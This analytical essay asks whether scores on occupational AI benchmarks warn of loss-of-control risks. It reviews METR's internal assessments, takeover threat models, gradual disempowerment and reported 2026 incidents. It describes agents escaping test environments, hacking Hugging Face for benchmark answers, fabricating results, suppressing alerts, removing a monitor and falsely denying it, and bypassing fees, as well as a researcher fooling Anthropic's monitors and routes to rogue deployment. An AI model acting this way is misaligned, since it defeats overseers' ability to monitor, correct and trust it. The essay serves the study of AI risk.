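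Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. Some of that difference may be luck because there were so few tasks, but it suggests that models with similar general scores can differ considerably at actual work.

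GDPx, a harder test of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave much lower scores. It covers 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and allows up to eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the best model completed 12% of the tasks in November 2026, and every model scored zero in law. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the same model on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

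A perfect score may partly mean that ExploitBench has become too easy, so these percentages can't be compared directly. A controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* is more informative. In it, the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. The same model completed only 2.7% of the tasks on GDPx, so someone who judged it by its professional work would probably not have guessed that it could break into a browser with more than 200 million users.

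Safety measures can also make scores a less accurate measure of ability. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra rises to first place when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The result is impressive because human experts had studied these methods closely. It came within weeks of Epoch AI's finding that the best public models couldn't meet its standard for routine staff work.

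The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the unreleased models may also be better at office work than the public ones, and finding a mathematical weakness is only part of what an attack would take. But security skills could plausibly advance faster, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack works, which makes it easy to train models on many attempts. Checking automatically whether a research plan is worth pursuing is much harder. Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are both failures of judgment.

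This reasoning doesn't apply to every risk-relevant capability. Persuading a wary engineer and staying hidden for months are hard to check automatically, so models may be no better at them than at office work. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the remaining unevenness in the strongest public model's abilities as less obvious than the simple errors of earlier models. That makes it harder to predict from ordinary use which abilities are ahead.

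### What does a warning threshold need?

A developer might promise stricter safeguards once its model reaches a certain score on an occupational benchmark. This threshold works only if the model reaches that score before it becomes dangerously good at, for example, hacking. Three kinds of evidence might seem to support that ordering, but some help more than others.

A correlation across models helps predict which of two models is the better hacker, but it doesn't show whether either is dangerous. If every hacking score in the invented table were 15 points higher, the correlation with accounting scores would still be 0.92, but the models would reach any given level of hacking much sooner.

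Similar growth over time is more useful because it keeps the gap between two abilities stable, but that gap can be large. If hacking were as far ahead of office work as software was ahead of computer use in METR's 2025 comparison, a developer that waited for office work to reach the same time horizon would act almost two years late.

Equal levels of work ability and dangerous ability at one date would make the threshold easy to set, but they aren't necessary. A developer that knows hacking is well ahead can set the threshold at a lower work score. The developer does need to know how the work score relates to the dangerous ability at the level where the danger begins, and that relationship must continue to hold for new models. Correlation and similar growth help only by making such a relationship more credible.

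In the invented table, suppose that a hacking score of 50 is dangerous. An accounting threshold of 40 would flag all three models that score at least that high on hacking, but it would also wrongly flag Medium A. If a developer then trained a new model mainly on security, and it scored 30 on accounting and 70 on hacking, the threshold would miss it. The earlier correlation was real, but it depended on developers improving both abilities together, as in Epoch AI's contingent case.

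Researchers can establish how occupational scores relate to a dangerous capability only by testing that capability directly on at least some models, and they would have to repeat those tests as training methods change. Between tests, a high occupational score could still be useful as an easily obtained signal that it is time to test again, but a low score would be a poor reason not to.

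## Could an AI escape control before it can do most jobs?

An AI could probably start acting outside its developer's control well before it could do most jobs. Staying outside that control while people try to stop it is harder, and surviving without people would take a very wide range of work, much of it physical. An occupational score may therefore be a reasonable warning sign that an AI could survive without people, but a poor one that it could start acting outside its developer's control.

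### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that AI could become dangerous before it transforms the economy. His *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* responds to researchers who used world GDP growth to judge how soon or how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Some people had told him, for example, that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth.

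His argument has five steps:

1. What matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before a visible takeover, and it may be a drawn-out period instead of a single day.
2. Faster economic growth would be an effect of advances in AI, so it would come some time after AI gained the abilities that cause it.
3. A point of no return would also be an effect of advances in AI, and would also follow the abilities that cause it after some delay.
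4. The two sets of abilities may differ, and so may the two delays.
5. Anyone who expects the two events to come together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

A point of no return is a broader idea than loss of control. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI creates, even though no AI has escaped control.

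The five steps show only that the two events could come in either order, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth might speed up first. His stronger claim, that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, relies on a list of scenarios. The skills for winning a political or military struggle might be easier to develop than the skills for transforming an economy. Automating many jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people, but a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could still give a political faction its power.

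Transforming an economy may also take longer than taking power. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, while an AI seeking power may only have to neutralize its opponents. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those opponents as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. An AI might defeat them just by helping to convince the authorities that existing safety measures were working.

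As a precedent, he points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

Kokotajlo argues that having several such scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth speeds up. That is true, but someone could also list many scenarios in which growth comes first. Kokotajlo's list is good evidence that the order is uncertain, but weaker evidence about which order is more likely.

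Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to speed up first. Kokotajlo reports one of Christiano's reasons in a later comment on the forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. AI products may take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could use one generation of AI to speed up the economy before a substantially better one arrives. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, but he has more recently described a path on which an economy of robots run by superintelligent AI comes before an AI takeover, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with him. On that path, the point of no return could still come before the takeover.

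### Does his fork apply to task suites?

Kokotajlo also considers two cases, and growth is a poor signal in both. If the strategically important skills arrive together, AI could go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and growth would probably speed up only after the point of no return. If they arrive at different times, the skills that speed up growth could come before or after the dangerous ones.

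His target was GDP, and an occupational task suite differs from GDP in one important way. GDP changes only after people have put AI to use, while a suite can measure what a model is able to do before anyone deploys it. The warning that growth gives can be written as

warning from growth = (P + p) − (E + e)

where E is the year in which AI gains the skills to transform the economy, e is the delay before growth speeds up, P is the year in which AI gains the dangerous skills, and p is the delay before the point of no return. A negative result means that the warning comes too late. For a task suite, e is close to zero, so the warning is (P + p) − E.

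The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, AI gains economically important skills in year 5, growth speeds up four years later, and the point of no return comes one year after AI gains the dangerous skills.

| Case | Dangerous skills | Point of no return | Warning from growth | Warning from a task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills arrive together | Year 5 | Year 6 | 3 years late | 1 year early |
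| Dangerous skills arrive first | Year 2 | Year 3 | 6 years late | 2 years late |

Kokotajlo's points about cost and slow deployment only make e longer, so they are objections to using GDP as a measure but not to using a benchmark suite. A suite can record the abilities of an AI that costs a million dollars a day, provided that someone pays for the test. He also argues that an AI may have some skills without others, which would change the gap between P and E and make both measures less reliable.

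If the skills do arrive together, a broad suite could be a good signal. Kokotajlo describes a middle stage in which AI can do everything, but badly and expensively. GDP might not change much during that stage, but scores on the suite would rise across many occupations. How much warning this gives depends on how long the stage lasts. If it lasted two months, a developer that tested its models twice a year could miss it.

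Another of his scenarios would make both GDP and public test scores weaker indicators of AI capabilities. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market. Benchmarks can measure a model before deployment only if someone with access runs them, and outsiders learn the results only if that person publishes them.

Current AI seems to be somewhere between the two branches of the fork, because models' abilities tend to rise together but can still be at very different levels. Kokotajlo allows for this by treating the fork as a matter of degree. A benchmark suite is most useful as a warning when dangerous skills are behind ordinary ones or only slightly ahead, but a developer can't tell how the two compare from the occupational score alone.

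### What METR found inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed AI agents in use inside companies in February and March 2026, provides some evidence on whether an AI could escape control before it can do most jobs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies used them. Most outside evaluators see only a model that a company is about to release.

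METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and the companies' accounts of what agents did for them. It also set eight open-ended challenges, one of which required agents to hack METR's infrastructure.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust in the following months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

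The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as it is when an agent rebuilds an existing program or looks for security flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. So they were strong in some of the skills that would help them start a rogue deployment but weak in those that would help them protect it.

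There are no published labor-market scores for the same internal models in the same two months, so the closest evidence of how much ordinary work AI could do at the time comes from public models tested a little later. By May 2026, the best public models scored above 70 on GDPval but below 50 on JobBench. A developer that had promised to tighten its safeguards at a score of 50 would have had to act under GDPval but not under JobBench.

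Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who writes about AI forecasting, gave a better indication in January 2026, when she rejected the suggestion that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, could outperform people at most economically valuable work. She wrote that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which made them less successful on long, open-ended projects. If she and METR were both right, AI plausibly became able to start a small rogue deployment before it could do most jobs.

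A measure of autonomy would have given a clearer signal than the occupational suites did. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite was reaching the limit of what it could measure in the same month that METR judged rogue deployments plausible.

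### Starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one

A rogue deployment inside an AI company doesn't require many of the abilities that an escape onto the open internet would. The company already owns the computers, pays for the electricity and stores the model, so an agent there doesn't need to find clients or pass a bank's identity check. This helps explain why agents that were good at software but unreliable at much other work could plausibly start a rogue deployment.

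Sustaining a rogue deployment mostly depends on avoiding detection, and METR tested how hard that is. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents for severe misbehavior, with only modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

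When METR assessed the most advanced models, they had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read that reasoning. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for those models. This protection depends on models being unable to plan something difficult without writing the plan down. No occupational benchmark suite measures this ability, because an accountant's client, for example, only cares whether the accounts are right. A model could therefore become much more dangerous in this respect without any change in its occupational scores.

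METR's evidence on AI agents' motives is mixed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. METR found that they often did this to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

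OpenAI disclosed a later incident that went further, in which its internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents escaped their isolated environment and found an unauthorized way to communicate with one another, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. They then coordinated an attack that lasted several days and eventually involved hundreds of agents.

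The incident is strong evidence that agents can start unauthorized activity and coordinate it on a considerable scale, but weaker evidence that they could sustain it. The agents were trying to get benchmark answers, so they had little reason to continue once they had them. Neither account describes them surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. GDPval doesn't directly test the skills they used, which were hacking and coordinating with other agents.

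### Karnofsky's case for numbers

Lasting loss of control may require much broader ability, because an AI would have to combine many capabilities while people tried to stop it. An AI that could do that could probably also do a great many jobs.

Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Many earlier accounts, including Bostrom's, instead describe an AI far more intelligent than people.

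His example starts with an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He uses estimates from an earlier forecasting report by Cotra to calculate that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number of copies is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

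The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. They could also research how to run AI more efficiently, which would allow more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks they could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way around it. They might use bribes, threats or promises to get people to rent property and servers for them. They might also make a company's systems appear to be doing profitable work while using the machines for something else.

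If Karnofsky's scenario is the right threat model, the range of jobs AI can do is clearly relevant. The remote worker he describes is close to what GDPval is meant to test for, and a benchmark suite showing that AI can do nearly all computer-based work to a professional standard would be a serious warning.

But the argument shows that broad ability might be sufficient, not that it is necessary. The workers who matter most in his scenario are scientists, software engineers, financial traders and whoever recruits the human allies. Several hundred million copies that were excellent at those jobs but very bad at teaching or property management would be almost as dangerous. A warning triggered only by a rise in the average score across all occupations would come too late for them.

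Having more copies also can't make up for every weakness. If a model is poor at stealth, all of its copies are too, and more copies give investigators more chances to notice something. Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the copies sharing a goal and coordinating, which he assumes so that he can ask whether an attack would succeed. His estimate of the number of copies comes from a forecast of computing costs and doesn't describe any existing system.

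### Does capability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different part of the argument. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing, but argue that loss of control would also require capable systems to acquire a lot of power and people to then fail to control them.

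Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence have given up too easily on stopping capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power, and rely instead on making sure powerful systems have the right goals. To limit systems' power, they recommend established engineering methods, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires and adding "circuit breakers" that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

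They also argue that businesses have good reasons to be careful and won't let an AI make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, so a system that ignored its instructions would fail early. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would rule out one common route to power.

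Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is useful because no capability test can show how much access a company will give a model. But their optimism about how careful companies will be is harder to reconcile with the events of 2026. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, and that AI companies were using agents for significant engineering work. So misbehavior did not keep these systems out of important jobs, at least in the industry that knows most about them. However, METR also found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior, and closer monitoring is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

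The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, raises another objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its researchers predict that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do things people now think AI can't. In their newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

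Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. This supports the AI Futures Project's view on speed but doesn't show whether faster progress gives AI systems more power. It also fits one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which AI research speeds up so much that dangerous systems exist before earlier ones have had time to affect the economy.

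### Could AI keep going without people?

Becoming fully independent of people would require AI to do a wider range of jobs than any other outcome would. Cotra calls this outcome a self-sufficient AI population. The AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human died suddenly.

This would take many kinds of work. Robots would have to maintain power plants, repair buildings and replace worn-out chips. To grow, the AI population would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers. Each of these jobs depends on suppliers, whose work the AI systems would also have to take over.

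In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when AI might no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's main reason is that progress in the physical world is slow. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not much use, even if it can do everything a person can until then. Robots would also have to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces all over the world. Much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories exists only in their workers' heads, so an AI with all the textbooks might take decades to restart the factories.

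Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that unwritten knowledge, and that smarter systems will be better at learning by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might find a route that doesn't involve humanoid robots, perhaps using tiny self-replicating machines. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly intelligence can overcome physical obstacles, and no current test of office work would resolve it.

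But does an AI need to be self-sufficient to escape control? It would if it had to survive human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes a study he led of how AI might cause extinction. His team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support.

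The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI wouldn't need all of this at the start. Once people lost control, they probably wouldn't regain it, and the AI could take as long as it needed to acquire the rest. In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple similarly put an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away, but extinction 10 to 20 years away.

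The Observatory's objection is right about the order of events, but it may underestimate how much an AI's dependence on people would help them regain control. If an AI needs people to run its power stations, those people can refuse. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that if AI wants resources humans have, mutually beneficial cooperation ends once it neither needs humans nor cares about them. The paper connects this to proposals for governing AI through chips and data centers, since controlling these would preserve people's leverage.

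Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. She therefore warns against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient to put safeguards in place.

She suggests tracking how many people the current AI population needs to keep it running, which she guesses is tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that it could fall that far before robots can do nearly everything, because the necessary jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to work at that mine.

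An occupational suite could help track this number, but only if it included the right occupations. GDPval covers predominantly digital jobs, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that AI could repair a power station. Weighting occupations by wages wouldn't help much, since a maintenance technician in a chip factory may matter far more to an AI's survival than many better-paid managers elsewhere.

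## Does doing ordinary jobs itself create a risk of losing control?

It could, in two ways. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, so people may lose influence if AI does that work instead. An AI that does a job also needs access to the systems the job involves, which gives it more opportunity to cause harm if it exceeds its instructions.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

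Workers at a power station have leverage over their employer, their government and any AI that needs electricity, because all three need them to keep working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this leverage through ordinary business and political decisions, without any AI trying to take power. This would be passive loss of control across a whole society.

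Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies and governments currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence them simply because neither can function without human labor and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that labor and thinking, both sources of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
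4. Institutions already reward some behavior that is bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. A company with more economic power, for example, can use it to change the law in its favor.
6. If many institutions drift at once, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

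The dependence in step 2 is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Governments need workers to produce goods and pay taxes, and soldiers and police to carry out orders. A government that loses public support therefore risks strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. It would have less to fear if AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing.

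CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part with an imaginary company that makes hammers. The owner can buy robots that make hammers much faster than the company's workers, and AI agents that can run the business side. Buying them makes sense for the owner, and competitors who refuse may go out of business, so people could lose power without anyone involved wanting that.

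The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use this comparison, as does *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. *Position* says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Those two countries suggest a milder outcome, in which people live fairly comfortably but have little say in how their country is run. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

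### Would ownership, votes and AI advisers protect people?

Tom Davidson, who proposed measuring AI by the economic value of the tasks it can do, disputes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He points out that people can lose their wages and still own property. All income will go to the human owners of capital unless AI systems earn wages, in which case governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

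Davidson accepts that a small group might own most of this wealth, but he objects to the claim that everyone would lose power, including heads of government and the people who run AI companies. He argues that leaders with aligned AI could get truthful advice about whether they were about to lose control, and would have every reason to act on it. He thinks all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

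Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about taxes by arguing that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on benefits or investments needs the government to keep paying the benefits or protecting the investments. If the government no longer needs that person's work, it has less reason to do either.

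In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that people with personal AI advisers would still be at a disadvantage, because companies and governments would have AI systems too and could usually afford better ones. A clever person who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its human lawyers. That may be much harder when the company uses AI and can spend thousands of times as much on computing. A company's AI systems could also share information and work toward one goal, while millions of personal advisers would serve people who want different things.

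Kulveit still thinks personal advisers would help, but he also wants a state designed to empower its citizens. He acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how bargaining between AI systems of unequal ability would turn out, so his pessimism about it is partly a guess.

People would presumably keep the right to vote, but a formal power can stop having any real effect. British laws still require the monarch's approval, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. If officials relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws, elected politicians might end up in a similar position. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is poor evidence that rulers give up power without noticing.

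People might also fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. In a bank run, for example, customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly produce protest movements and new laws long before AI has replaced most workers.

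This objection makes it less plausible that people would steadily lose power until they had none. But resistance works best while institutions still need the people resisting, since a strike has little effect on an employer that has already replaced its workers. The objection is therefore strongest if people recognize the problem early.

Together, the objections give stronger reason to think that a few people would keep their power than that most people would. Both outcomes depend on how much human work AI replaces, which is close to what an occupational task suite is meant to measure.

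### Why adoption matters more than test scores

On this account, economic weights are close to the right ones, because an occupation's share of all wages roughly indicates how much employers depend on its workers and how much tax those workers can pay. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control in which AI's displacement of human workers is one of the steps. A broad rise in AI's ability to do paid work would therefore be direct evidence about this risk, even if the AI were no good at hacking or hiding.

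But wages are a poor measure of some of the ties between governments and citizens that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The usual US wage statistics exclude soldiers, although a government that could replace its soldiers with AI would lose a strong reason to care what the public thinks. Judges and tax officials count only in proportion to their pay.

A larger problem is that a test score measures what work AI could do, while people lose leverage only when employers hand work over to AI. The share of work handed over is the sum of w × u across domains, where w is a domain's share of wages and u is the share of its work that AI now does. The figures in this table are invented.

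| Domain | Share of wages | Work AI can do | Work AI does, year 1 | Work AI does, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 60% | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| All other work | 40% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 60% | 13% | 34% |

An occupational benchmark would give the AI a score of 60% in both years, but society's dependence on AI more than doubles.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI use in the US ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. They also caution that benchmarks based on real work may not reliably predict what happens to jobs and wages after deployment.

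Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for evidence that people had delegated work. They collected about 888,000 public files of instructions people had written for AI agents to follow on particular tasks, and measured how closely the files matched nearly 18,000 O*NET task statements. Someone who writes such a file probably intends to hand over the task repeatedly, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question may only be experimenting.

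As pay rose, the match got closer among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but weaker among those that require a master's degree or more. The availability of suitable AI tools didn't explain the drop. A wage-weighted test score could therefore overstate how much of the best-paid work people have handed over to AI. The evidence is indirect, because the files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and a published file doesn't show how often anyone uses it.

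Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income and AI's share of GDP. These measures would miss a company that keeps its managers on full pay while they approve whatever an AI recommends. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests measures that would catch this: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the AI handles.

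A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right, so it would help to know how often people catch its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

### How jobs give AI access and permissions

Ordinary work is also relevant to active loss of control, because most jobs require an AI to have some power to act. The three features of a deployment that Bengio and colleagues describe (criticality, access and permissions) depend heavily on the job. The table compares two typical cases.

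| Feature | Customer-service agent | Agent that runs cloud infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A mistake usually affects one customer | A mistake can interrupt services that many organizations rely on |
| Access | Conversations and some customer records | Servers, stored data and networks |
| Permissions | Answering questions and perhaps issuing small refunds | Creating or deleting servers, moving data and changing settings |

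The same model would be much more dangerous in a job with access to cloud infrastructure than as a customer-service chatbot. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI with that access may be able to create new computing resources or copy model weights out, which the chatbot can't do. The chatbot could still try to influence the thousands of people it may talk to, but it has far fewer ways to keep itself running.

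Economic weights are a poor guide to this kind of risk. Systems administrators earn a very small share of US wages, but an AI that does their work may need access to an organization's most important computers. An employer may grant that access because the AI has done well on ordinary tasks. Getting better at ordinary jobs can therefore increase the risk by changing where people deploy a model, even if the model is no better at evading control. Bengio and colleagues add that competition may discourage companies from limiting permissions when the limits are expensive or slow to set up.

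Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to separate an agent's behavior from its surroundings. On each attempt at a task, the chance that an agent does something outside its approved limits is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Suppose that a task is impossible within the limits, the agent can keep trying indefinitely, and no monitor intervenes. If the chances stay constant, the agent will eventually cross the limits with probability

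e / (e + g)

where g is the chance on each attempt that it stops safely, for example by telling a person that the task can't be done.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of trying to cross a limit on each attempt and a 2% chance of stopping. If the environment blocks 95% of its tries to cross, the agent has about a 2% chance of ever getting through. If the environment blocks only 20%, the chance is about 29%. Raising the chance of stopping to 10% per attempt would cut that 29% to about 7%. Real cases are more complicated because, as Bouke acknowledges, what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment allows.

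### What happened in 2026

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on October 3, an agent suppressed automatic security alerts. Someone had earlier told it not to send Slack messages, and it decided that this covered the alerts too. On October 6, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, and later wrongly claimed that it hadn't.

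Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI says the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation for it, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* notes that the findings don't establish that either agent deliberately tried to deceive anyone or evade oversight.

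An occupational test might have missed both problems. The second agent removed the monitor to match a reference version of the program, so a grader who only compared the two versions might have given it full marks.

Anthropic reported a wider range of cases on October 9. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given, which the company calls persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one test, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. In another case, Claude obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee while a company researcher was using it for internal work. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude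 AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents stole benchmark answers, was much more serious, but it also began with an assigned task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes powerful agents with a lot of time and money to spend on a task they couldn't complete. They ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public models.

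OpenAI's investigation suggests one way such behavior can develop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. The training process sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied the answer and received credit for completing the task.

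If developers reward agents only for finishing tasks, the same training could raise occupational scores and make agents more likely to exceed the limits set for them. The evidence so far comes from a few disclosures and doesn't show how large this effect is, or whether training on office work also produces it.

Some incidents had less to do with a model's tendencies. In cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026, Claude models attacked real organizations' systems after testers told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. They were doing what the test asked and had been given reason to think the systems were not real.

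Bouke reviewed 22 reported incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them, the agent continued instead of stopping, and in six, the task was impossible within the approved limits. The environment allowed an unauthorized action to succeed in 20 of the 22. That figure probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, since companies are less likely to report an attempt that a safeguard blocked.

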